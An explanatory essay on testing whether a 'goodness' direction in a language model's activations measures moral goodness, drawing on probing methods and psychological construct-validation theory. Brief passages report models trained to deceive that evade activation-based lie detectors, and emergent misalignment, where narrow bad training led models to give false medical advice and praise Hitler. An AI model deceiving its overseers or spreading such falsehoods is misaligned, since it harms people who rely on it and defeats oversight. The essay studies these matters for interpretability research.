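# Testing whether a direction in a language model's activations measures moral goodness when there is no criterion to check it against

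## Moral directions in language models and the missing criterion

Language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. While a model processes a sentence, it computes many internal numbers, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to properties of the sentence, such as its sentiment or truth. To look for morality, some researchers give a model sentences about kind and cruel acts, compare the internal numbers for the two groups, and extract a pattern that distinguishes the groups. They can then use the pattern to assign a number to any act they describe. Checking whether that number measures how morally good the act is would require an independent measure of moral goodness, which nobody has.

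### Activations, directions and scores

A model passes its text through a stack of layers. At each token, after each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, the activation. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, there are 16 layers and each activation has 2,048 numbers. A direction is a vector in the same space. Projecting an activation *h* onto a direction *v* of length one gives a single number, the score:

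*s* = *v* · *h* = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + …

Studies differ in how they get a single activation for a whole sentence. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last token, while *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages the activations over all tokens. Both methods assume that the model stores the property roughly linearly, so that a sentence with more of the property has an activation further along one direction.

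There are two common ways to find a direction, and both start from sentences that someone has labeled good or bad. One is to subtract the mean activation of the bad sentences from the mean activation of the good ones and scale the result to length one:

*v* = (*μ*₊ − *μ*₋) / ‖*μ*₊ − *μ*₋‖

The other is to train a probe, a simple model that reads a property off activations. A logistic probe estimates the probability that a sentence belongs to the good group as

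*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The direction is then *w* / ‖*w*‖.

The two methods can disagree. In a hypothetical model, each activation has only two numbers. A good act adds (1, 0) to the activation, and a bad act adds (−1, 0). The wording also affects the activation, with formal wording adding (2, 2) and casual wording adding (−2, −2).

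| Sentence | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good act, casual wording | (−1, −2) | −1 | 0.71 |
| Good act, plain wording | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Good act, formal wording | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.71 |
| Bad act, casual wording | (−3, −2) | −3 | −0.71 |
| Bad act, plain wording | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.71 |
| Bad act, formal wording | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.71 |

The good sentences average (1, 0) and the bad ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0), which is exactly the direction in which goodness moves an activation here. With a cut-off at zero, it classifies only four of the six sentences correctly, because formality also affects the score. A logistic probe finds the direction (0.71, −0.71), which is at right angles to formality, and classifies all six correctly, but this direction is 45 degrees away from the true one. Adding (1, −1) to an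 activation is the same as adding (1, 0) twice and subtracting (1, 1) once, so it would make the act better and the wording more casual.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this situation for directions that separate true from false statements. In real models, they found that difference-of-means probes classified statements about as well as logistic regression probes, and that the difference-of-means directions had more influence on the model's output.

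The difference of means is correct in the example only because both groups contain the same mix of casual and formal wording. Without the casual good act and the formal bad act, the difference would be (4, 2), which is tilted about 27 degrees towards formality. Formality is a nuisance attribute here, meaning a property other than the target that affects the score. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, nobody can list all the nuisance attributes, let alone balance them.

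A direction that sorts sentences perfectly may still play no part in what the model does. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Researchers therefore change the activations while the model runs and look for a change in the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations (*h* + *αv*), and ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along it (*h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*). The effects can be erratic, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found steering less reliable where the two groups of activations overlapped more along the direction.

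### Moral topic and moral goodness

Many of the moral directions in the literature identify a moral topic rather than separate good from bad. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learned to tell sentences that touch on its category from matched neutral sentences. A companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), gives the typical pair "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A high score on the resulting direction means that a sentence involves a moral concern. Yu and colleagues contrast sentences about one foundation with sentences about the others, or with breaches of social convention. Their care direction indicates that care is at stake, which is true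 of both neglecting a child and rescuing one.

A goodness direction has to separate morally good acts from morally bad ones. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, built one by taking the difference between the mean activations for 48 sentences about morally good acts and 48 about morally bad ones. The good set includes smuggling clean water into a war zone at the risk of being shot, and the bad set includes setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. Both examples concern morality, so a direction that only detected moral subject matter would not separate them.

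Some evidence suggests that models learn the two distinctions at different times. The companion paper by Reblitz-Richardson also includes pairs in which the verb stays the same and the moral verdict depends on the context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. During the training of OLMo-2 1B, a probe could distinguish pairs like betrayed/greeted after about 1,000 steps, but pairs like protect/humiliate only after about 5,000. Reblitz-Richardson warns that this timing partly reflects how easily single words distinguish the pairs. Still, a result about topic directions should not count as a result about goodness directions without further argument.

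### The motive for finding a goodness direction

Much of the interest in moral directions comes from AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people would want them to pursue. Attempts to write down what is good have failed. But a model trained on human text has presumably learned some concept of goodness, just as it has learned concepts of chess and France, so some propose to find that concept inside the model and use it to set the system's goal.

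A commenter on the LessWrong post *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* finds research on emergent misalignment encouraging. In that research, models trained to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing bad code, also behaved badly in unrelated ways, such as giving false medical advice or praising Hitler. Often one or a few directions controlled the change. The commenter infers that a model's grasp of morality depends on a very small part of its activation space, and hopes for an "emergent alignment" in which training a model to be good in many respects makes it good in the rest.

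Another commenter objected that the inference confuses a scale with a concept. The direction indicates where the things a model is currently processing fall on a goodness axis the model already has. A model probably also has one direction, or a handful, for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The first commenter largely accepted this and restated the view, saying that the direction gives a linear scale of goodness, while the concept presumably lies in the weights that read the direction and connect it to everything else the model has learned. That still limits the size of the concept, since all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model fit into about eight gigabytes.

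The objection seems right, and it matters for the alignment proposal. Aiming a system at its goodness direction means aiming it at whatever concept of goodness it has learned, including any mistakes. The vector's shortness has no bearing on whether that concept is sound.

### What there is to check a score against

A criterion is an accepted, independent measure of the property being tested. For example, a thermometer maker can check a new instrument in melting ice and boiling water. Truth probes can be checked in nearly the same way. Marks and Tegmark used statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which anyone can see is false.

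Lie probes are harder to test, because a lie requires that the model believe the opposite of its output. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) studied lies told on instruction using trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took the correct answer as evidence of belief. For models trained to deceive, they surveyed seven existing families and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then built 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning. On these, the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that use activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is guessing. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is circular, since proving what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, although the correct answers to the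 trivia questions are not in dispute.

Cho and colleagues built a direction for economic value as well as a moral one. They derived the economic direction from expensive and cheap objects and checked it against the retail prices of other objects, finding correlations from 0.49 to 0.78 in three models. They checked the moral direction against people's ratings of 464 scenarios. An object's price is a fact that doesn't depend on what raters think of the object, but the moral scenarios had no such independent measure.

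Sharkey and colleagues point out that every probe needs a labeling function, which assigns the right answer to each training example, and that the method only works for concepts precise enough to yield good data. For morality, the labeling function is a person or, increasingly, a model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate sentences for Reblitz-Richardson's pairs, and a language model helped filter them. Careful studies use many raters and report how well they agree. In Cho and colleagues' main set of test sentences, an average of 41 people rated each item, with an agreement of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the raters share a standard, but it cannot show that the standard is correct. If all the raters were wrong about the treatment of animals, for instance, a probe that copied their error would score higher than one that avoided it.

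Even cases that seem beyond dispute, such as torturing a child for fun, can't show that a direction measures moral goodness in particular. Such cases are also painful, repellent, forbidden, and condemned by nearly everyone who writes about them, so a direction for any of these properties would pass the same test. Psychologists had the same difficulty measuring intelligence and anxiety, and they responded with construct validation, which tests a measure by its relations to other measures instead of by a criterion.

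### Rival readings of a goodness score

A direction that separates good acts from bad ones may track something other than moral goodness. At least six other explanations are worth testing, and more than one can be true, since a direction may blend several properties.

- Valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant something is. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a search for a valence direction in 14 language models, seven of which yielded one that correlated above 0.85 with human data. A painful operation that saves a patient is unpleasant and good.
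- Assent, or whether the model accepts a statement as true. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, derived an axis from a model's support for or opposition to 175 value statements. Scores on it correlated at 0.964 with scores on a valence axis and at 0.995 with scores on an axis for the truth of claims about alphabetical order. A true report of a massacre ought to pull assent and goodness apart.
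- Any norm at all, moral or not. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, compared moral judgments with judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence in 14 models, and found that the same components produce them all. A rude remark and an ugly mural fall short of a standard without being wicked.
- The word "moral". Experimenters often end a prompt with "is morally", and most of the learned features that Liga and colleagues had located by comparing moral with neutral prompts turned out to respond to that word more than to the act described.
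- What the model prefers or is trying to do. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the model Qwen3-8B for whether the model is on the right track in its task, which is a kind of "good" with no morality in it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) puts three questions about the same dilemma, whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. A score that follows the answer to the last question measures an inclination.
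- What people call good. Models learn from human writing and researchers check them against human ratings, so a direction for prevailing moral opinion would do well on every test that uses either. For the other five readings an experimenter can write sentences on which the reading and goodness come apart, and most people will agree on which is which. Here the telling cases are the ones where most people are wrong, and no panel of raters can supply the labels for those.

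## How psychologists validate a measure without a criterion

The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test developers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea and the reasoning behind it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A 1959 article added a way to tell whether two scores agree because they measure the same property or only because they come from the same method.

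### Four kinds of validation

The committee distinguished four kinds of validation, and three of them rely on something the tester already accepts. In predictive validation, the tester compares scores with a later outcome. A block test is useful to an employer if high scorers turn out to be better workers, even if the employer doesn't care how well they handle blocks. In concurrent validation, the tester compares scores with another measure taken at about the same time, for instance by giving pupils both a dictation and the multiple-choice spelling test that might replace it. In content validation, the tester defines a body of material, such as the words in a dictionary, and systematically samples test items from it.

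Psychologists use construct validation when no criterion or body of content fully defines the property they want to measure. If a tester checked a doubtful criterion against a better one, they would then have to check the better one too, and so on without end.

A criterion is sometimes no better than the test it is supposed to check. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain drawing test are compulsively rigid, and who checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him rigid because, though easy-going on the whole, he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots, so the rating shouldn't automatically override the test. Human ratings of moral scenarios have much the same weakness as a check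 on a direction in a model's activations.

Psychologists still have to validate some measures without a criterion. *Measures of Psychological Mindedness* (2025) is a systematic review of tests of people's capacity to reflect on thoughts and feelings. It found no gold standard for the trait and judged the tests by whether their scores related to other measures as hypothesized.

### The nomological network

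Suppose students' scores on a questionnaire, test X, correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) This correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish what the test measures. A psychologist might interpret test X as a measure of proneness to anxiety, but it could instead measure academic ambition, for example, since ambitious students might also sweat at the news.

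Cronbach and Meehl then add more hypothetical results. Test X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Patients with anxiety states have the highest average score, followed by patients with reactive depression, people without a diagnosis and people with psychopathic personalities. The correlations with social class, career plans and values are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation for the scores. A psychologist can now be fairly confident that test X measures anxiety, provided that the current theory of anxiety explains the correlations that were found and doesn't predict any that were missing.

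The laws behind such expectations form a *nomological network*. Some laws connect observable things, such as sweating when threatened with failing psychology and sweating when threatened with failing mathematics. Others connect a construct to something observable, such as anxiety to sweating, or connect two constructs, such as anxiety and depression. The laws can be statistical, and a construct can be connected to observations only indirectly, but at least some laws in its network must involve observable things, because otherwise no result could count against the construct.

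Cronbach and Meehl hold that saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs, a view that the psychometrician Denny Borsboom has since attacked. They accept that nobody yet knows precisely what anxiety is, because nobody knows all the laws. The network of laws also explains how very different procedures can measure one property. No single instrument measures the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room, but physicists use the word "temperature" for both because a single theory connects them.

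Researchers have to agree on roughly the same network before they can validate a test together. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks on others and another also includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Moral goodness could easily raise the same problem. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will expect a different score for a broken promise than someone who thinks promises must be kept whatever the outcome.

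Varied predictions support a measure more strongly than a large number of similar ones. The "psychopathic deviate" scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, was developed using hospital patients whom doctors had diagnosed as asocial and amoral. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and high school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. It is hard to name one criterion that covers both the hunters and the actors. But any clinician familiar with the questionnaire could have guessed all three results from a rough idea of the trait, and a rival account of what the scale measures would have to predict all three too.

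### Kinds of evidence

Cronbach and Meehl describe several kinds of study that bear on a construct. In most of them, a high number can count for or against the measure, depending on what the theory predicts.

The simplest method is to compare groups that should differ on the measure. Thurstone and Chave tested their scale of attitudes toward the church on church members and people who did not attend. If the groups had scored alike, that would have been strong evidence against the scale. Perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because some people who attend church presumably dislike it. Similarly, an item on an intelligence test should become easier as children get older, but an item that correlated at 0.95 with age in an elementary school would look like a measure of age.

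If two tests measure the same construct, their scores should correlate. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many tests, can show that a supposed construct is really two. Correlations between items within a test are harder to interpret. If dominance is a general trait, items about dominating others in different settings should correlate at least weakly. But items can also correlate for reasons unrelated to the trait. On one test of interpreting data, for example, scores depended heavily on whether people tended to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question.

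Other studies look at how scores change after an intervention. Coaching that raises a pupil's intelligence test score casts doubt on the test only if the pupil's schoolwork doesn't improve too. Some experimenters have asked people to take a personality test truthfully and then again as if trying to impress an employer. A large shift between the two scores limits how much the score can reflect the person's character. The psychologist Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but not on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the maze was the better measure of planning. Such drastic interventions are rare in psychology, but anyone with access to a language model's activations can alter them at will.

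Researchers can also watch how people arrive at their answers. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores are not good evidence that they are weak at mathematics.

These methods don't yield a single validity coefficient, but they can sometimes set bounds on validity. The square of the correlation between two scores is the share of variance, or spread, that they have in common. Suppose a theorist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a practical puzzle that requires creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that does reflect creativity, and the true share would lie between 36% and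 84%. The upper bound depends on defining creativity as independent of knowledge. It would not carry over directly to goodness and pleasantness, which aren't independent, since cruelty is bad partly because it causes pain.

### What a failed prediction means

If test X had shown no relation to sweating, a psychologist could have explained the failure in three ways:

1. Test X does not measure anxiety.
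2. The theory is wrong, and anxiety does not make people sweat.
3. The study was faulty. Perhaps the students didn't believe that they had failed.

The result alone does not show which of these explanations is right. Cronbach and Meehl call the choice a gamble that should depend on how much other evidence supports the theory and how much supports the test. A researcher who revises the theory, for example by distinguishing two types of anxiety, has to test it on new data, because the revised theory may fit only the peculiarities of the first sample. Anyone who uses the test in practice should be stricter and not rely on it until its predictions fit the best available theory.

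A researcher whose goodness direction gives a low score to a kind lie has the same choice. The direction may track honesty instead of goodness, kind lies may in fact be bad, or the sentence may not have made clear that the lie was kind. Blaming the theory is probably more tempting in ethics than in the study of anxiety, because fewer independent results support moral theories.

People sometimes come to trust a test over the standard that first supported it. They first noticed temperature because some things feel hotter than others, and they took mercury thermometers seriously because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. Similarly, people first accepted Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' judgments. Yet by 1955, a psychologist who saw a child with an IQ of 135 and three teachers who called the child stupid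 would have asked what was distorting the teachers' judgment.

So a direction that researchers derived from human ratings could in principle become more trustworthy than the ratings. But the thermometer had support beyond its agreement with touch. Different observers got the same readings from it, melting points and gas pressures turned out to be more regular when people measured temperature with it, and eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. A goodness direction that contradicted its raters would need similar support.

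### Several traits, each measured by several methods

Two scores can correlate for the wrong reason. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike pointed out that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality, which is far too high to be believable. The raters presumably let an overall impression influence both ratings. This is an example of method variance, variation in scores that comes from the method of measurement rather than the trait being measured.

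Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed detecting it by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations. One of their tables uses tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each measured with both verbal and pictorial items.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
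|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The table has four kinds of cell:

- Same trait, same method (in parentheses). These are reliabilities, which indicate how well a test agrees with itself or a close copy.
- Same trait, different methods: 0.61 for mechanical knowledge and 0.51 for electrical. Campbell and Fiske call these validity values.
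- Different traits, same method: 0.63 for the verbal tests and 0.64 for the pictorial ones.
- Different traits, different methods: 0.49 and 0.45. These tests have neither subject nor format in common, so they serve as a baseline.

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first concerns convergent evidence and the rest concern discriminant evidence.

| Requirement | Values to compare | Result |
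|---|---|---|
| Validity values are clearly above zero | 0.61, 0.51 | Met |
| They exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods | 0.61, 0.51 against 0.49, 0.45 | Met, but barely for electrical knowledge |
| They exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method | 0.61, 0.51 against 0.63, 0.64 | Not met |
| The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method | Needs at least three traits | Not testable |

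Scores on the verbal mechanical test predict scores on the verbal electrical test slightly better than they predict scores on the pictorial mechanical test. Someone who had seen only the 0.61 correlation between the two mechanical tests would have thought they measured mechanical knowledge well. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor common to all four tests accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the format (verbal or pictorial) for a little over 21% and the subject for a little over 11%. The general factor could be experience in industrial workshops, which teaches people about both machines and wiring, or skill at multiple-choice tests, since all four were multiple-choice.

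Testing the requirement about patterns takes a larger study. In one, 124 first-year students of clinical psychology rated themselves on 22 traits, and teammates who had lived with them for six days rated them too. The correlations among traits in the self-ratings matched those in the teammates' ratings at 0.84. Even for the traits that did best, though, self-ratings sometimes correlated more strongly with teammates' ratings of a different trait. Self-rated assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness, but at 0.48 with their ratings of talkativeness.

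A high correlation with a test of something else can be enough to invalidate a test. An early test of social intelligence failed because its results showed no sign of a separate social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while its comprehension part correlated at 0.48 with comprehension in an ordinary test of mental ability.

Campbell and Fiske point out that convergence is easier to establish than discrimination. Agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to establish convergence, but a study can only show that a trait differs from the other traits it measured, not from every other trait. Separating a goodness direction from valence therefore doesn't show whether the direction tracks assent or prevailing opinion. Agreement between two directions is also weak evidence of convergence if they come from the same model, the same sentences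 and the same way of averaging activations, because the methods are too similar.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers correlations, so two measures can correlate weakly even when the things they measure are strongly related. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* illustrates random error with students who flip a coin before giving their age and add a year for heads or subtract one for tails. Every answer is off by a year, but the average of ten answers from one student will usually be close to that student's real age.

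In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how to undo the effect. Treat each score as a true part plus an error:

x = t + e and y = u + f

If the errors are random and unrelated to each other and to the true parts, then x and y vary together only because t and u do. The errors still make x and y more spread out. The reliability of x, written r_xx, is the share of its variance that comes from t, so the standard deviation of t is √r_xx times that of x. The same holds for y and u. The observed correlation is therefore the true correlation R multiplied by √(r_xx × r_yy), and dividing gives the correction:

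R = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. Then R = 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.70), which is about 0.80. With these reliabilities, two tests of exactly the same thing would correlate at only about 0.75.

*Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* warns that the reliabilities used to correct a correlation for measurement error must be calculated across the same units as the correlation, whether those are people or test items. In studies of moral directions, the correlation is usually across described acts, so the relevant reliability is how consistently raters or a model rank those acts.

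Applying the correction to the table of mechanical and electrical tests raises the validity values to 0.71 and 0.74 and the baseline to 0.63 and 0.59. The correction suggests that the electrical tests barely beat the baseline before mainly because they were unreliable. But different subjects in the same format now correlate at 0.79 and 0.86, which is still higher than the validity values, so the tests still fail that comparison.

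The correction does not remove method variance. If two questionnaires share a bias, their errors are correlated, which raises the observed correlation, and the formula magnifies the increase. High reliability also doesn't show that a test measures what its name suggests. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, gives the example of hair length as a measure of intelligence. A ruler measures hair length reliably, and studies would consistently find that women score higher than men, but the finding would have nothing to do with intelligence. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between measurements that use the most similar methods possible, and validity as agreement between measurements that use the most different methods possible.

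### Validating an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl had already remarked that psychologists validate a principle for drawing conclusions from a test, not the test itself. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, built a general theory on this point. He treated validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score, so the same score can support one interpretation and not another. Messick also stopped dividing validity into separate kinds. He made evidence about content and criteria part of the case for an interpretation, along with evidence about how people arrive at their answers, whether the scoring fits the structure of the property, whether the interpretation holds for other groups and tasks, how the scores relate to other measures, and what happens when people use them.

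On this account, a measure can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as a goodness direction would if it responded to harm but not to betrayal. It can also be too broad and pick up something irrelevant, as a history test does when students who know the history score badly because they read poorly. Nuisance attributes cause this second problem in activations. A measure can have both faults at once, and Messick thought all measures do to some degree.

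People often disagree about what counts as irrelevant to a test. For example, skill in explaining mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but relevant to a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Messick recommends arguing openly for what should count as irrelevant and using discriminant evidence to rule out rival interpretations.

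Messick's inclusion of consequences is more disputed, and some measurement specialists object that it makes the concept of validity cover too much. But Messick counts a test's bad effects against its validity only when they come from one of the two faults. If low scores harm people but describe them correctly, he regards that as a problem for social policy.

### The gap between theory and practice

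Schimmack complains that psychologists constantly cite Cronbach and Meehl but rarely do what they recommended. Most papers call a measure valid, as if validity were a matter of yes or no, and few test the network of predicted relationships they appeal to. *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research* (Flake, Pek and Hehman, 2017) examined 35 articles from a leading journal, which used 433 different scales, and found that 46% of the scales came with no reference to earlier validation. For 78% of the scales that had two or more items and no cited source, reliability was the only evidence given. In 18 cases, researchers justified merging separate scales by saying the combined scale was reliable, but a combined scale can be reliable even when its parts measure unrelated things. Even nonsense questionnaires can pass the usual statistical checks. *Measurement reliability, construct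 validity, and transparent reporting* (2026) found that both a set of large replication projects and the original studies rarely reported evidence of construct validity.

Schimmack's remedy has three parts: several independent methods, an explicit causal model of how the construct produces the scores, and a number for how much of each score's variance the construct explains. The number requires at least three methods. In the simplest model, the correlation between two measures of a construct is the product of each measure's own correlation with it. A correlation of 0.40 between self-ratings and friends' ratings could then mean that each has 40% valid variance, or that one is perfect and the other has 16%. A third measure settles the matter, because the valid share of measure 1 is

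r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

The formula can be applied to data Schimmack reports from a study of children with attention problems. Ratings of how well a child listens correlated at 0.56 between mothers and fathers, 0.45 between mothers and teachers, and 0.44 between fathers and teachers. The formula gives valid shares of about 58% for mothers, 54% for fathers and 35% for teachers. It assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Parents who talk to each other about their child probably violate that assumption, which would make the parents' ratings look more valid than they are and the teachers' ratings less valid.

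The same data show why a valid share needs discriminant evidence. The raters also judged how organized each child was. Two raters' ratings correlated at 0.42 on average when they judged the same quality, and at 0.40 when one judged listening and the other organization. A structural equation model, which fits unobserved causes to all the correlations at once, estimated the correlation between the two qualities themselves at 0.99. The raters were therefore agreeing about something real that was not specific to listening.

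Estimates of this kind tend to be low. Schimmack puts the valid share in rating scales at roughly 30% to 50%, and thinks a measure below 30% is unlikely to be very useful for testing theories. Michael Kane, a specialist in validity, has objected that most fields lack theories strong enough for this program. Schimmack replies that industrial psychologists have produced estimates using quite rudimentary causal theories. To make such an estimate for a goodness score, researchers would need at least a rudimentary theory of whether an act's goodness helps produce the score, or whether the score depends only on what people have written about similar acts.

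## The relations a goodness direction should show

To validate a goodness direction without a criterion, researchers need a list of the relations its scores should have to other things. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends drawing up such a list, called a nomological network, before writing any test. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning ability should correlate positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence. These predictions give only signs, and adding rough sizes would make them easier to disprove. If goodness scores should correlate moderately with pleasantness, a correlation of 0.95 contradicts the prediction even though the sign is right.

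Psychologists can often take the expected sizes of relations from earlier studies. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes an AI system that infers people's psychological traits from their posts, essays or survey answers. Its developers compared the correlations among the inferred traits with the median correlations in published studies, for 150 relations among 60 constructs. The signs matched for 91% to 93% of the relations, and the two sets of correlations correlated at about 0.81.

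Most of the correlations below for goodness are estimates based on what the words mean, and someone else could reasonably put them 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower. They assume a broad sample of described acts, from everyday ones to atrocities. A sample containing only tortures and rescues would push many of the correlations toward 1 or −1.

### Predicted relations

| Property | Expected correlation with the goodness score | Rival reading, and what it predicts instead |
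|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | −0.5 to −0.8 | Moral topic: zero or positive |
| Blame the agent deserves | −0.6 to −0.9 | Moral topic: zero or positive |
| Virtue the act displays | 0.5 to 0.8 | Valence: weaker, since brave and patient acts are often unpleasant |
| Strength of the reasons to do it | 0.4 to 0.7 | The model's preference: no relation where the model would act against the reasons |
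| Grammar of the sentence | About 0 | Any norm at all: positive |
| Price of objects in the sentence | About 0 | Any kind of value: positive |
| Pleasantness | 0.3 to 0.7 | Valence: close to 1 |
| Prudence | 0 to 0.3 | Any norm at all: much higher |
| Etiquette | 0.1 to 0.4 | Any norm at all: much higher |
| Factual truth of the sentence | About 0 | Assent: close to 1 |
| Popular approval | 0.5 to 0.8 | What people call good: close to 1 |

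Harm, blame, virtue and reasons are closely related to goodness, but each relation has exceptions. Most wrong acts hurt somebody, yet a surgeon hurts patients for their own benefit, and breaking a promise to a dead friend may hurt nobody. Wrongdoers usually deserve blame, though a small child may not. A vain person can make a generous gift. Although the goodness of an act is a reason to do it, people have other kinds of reasons too. Giving a kidney to a stranger is very good, but a parent of young children may have strong reasons against it. A direction that tracked only moral subject matter could not be negatively related to harm and positively related to virtue.

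Cho and colleagues took 17 acts, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote a sentence about each in four versions with increasingly bad grammar. People's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05 across the 68 sentences. On a scale from −10 to 10, they gave "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" 9.05 for morality and 8.88 for grammar, while "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" got 8.66 and −7.00. In a second set, each sentence mentioned a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a nurse's watch, and the object's price also correlated at 0.05 with the moral ratings. These correlations don't describe sentences in general, because Cho and colleagues built both sets to make the qualities vary independently. But the grammar ratings show that people can judge morality separately from grammar, and a goodness direction should also separate them on the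 same sentences.

A goodness direction should correlate with pleasantness, but only partly, because causing pain is usually wrong and relieving it is usually right. A correlation near zero would count against the direction, and so would a correlation near 1. The useful test cases are acts that are good but unpleasant, such as sitting with a dying stranger, and acts that are bad but can be pleasant, such as malicious gossip. Experimenters also have to specify whose pleasure they mean, since an act can be pleasant for the person who does it, the people it affects, or someone who reads about it.

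Prudence, which concerns what benefits the agent, should correlate weakly with goodness because people often benefit from being honest and often don't benefit from crime. But a thief can be prudent by planning well, and someone who can barely swim is imprudent to attempt a rescue. Etiquette overlaps with goodness a little more because many manners are ways of being considerate. Factual truth should be unrelated to goodness, because if a sentence reports that a man returned a lost wallet, the act described is equally good whether or not it happened.

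People tend to approve of good acts, so a goodness score should correlate with popular approval, but it should also be able to differ from it. Some historical cases can test this. In many slaveholding societies, most free people approved of returning a fugitive from slavery and condemned hiding one. A direction that gives hiding the fugitive the higher score is not simply tracking approval in the society described. It may still be tracking approval among the people who wrote the model's training text, nearly all of whom condemn slavery.

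All these relations should hold whether or not the prompt contains the word "moral". If they hold only when it does, the direction probably responds to the word.

Where two properties overlap, a correlation in the expected range doesn't establish that the score contains anything beyond the other property. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, propose two regressions for scores that researchers compute from texts. One predicts the score from the nuisance attributes *Z*, such as topic, style and length:

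score = *a* + *c*₁*Z*₁ + *c*₂*Z*₂ + … + error

If the prediction is nearly perfect, the score may be no more than a mixture of nuisance attributes. The other regression predicts an independent label *L*, usually a human judgment of the target property, from the score and the nuisance attributes together:

*L* = *a* + *b* × score + *d*₁*Z*₁ + *d*₂*Z*₂ + … + error

If *b* is clearly above zero, the score carries information about the target that the nuisance attributes lack.

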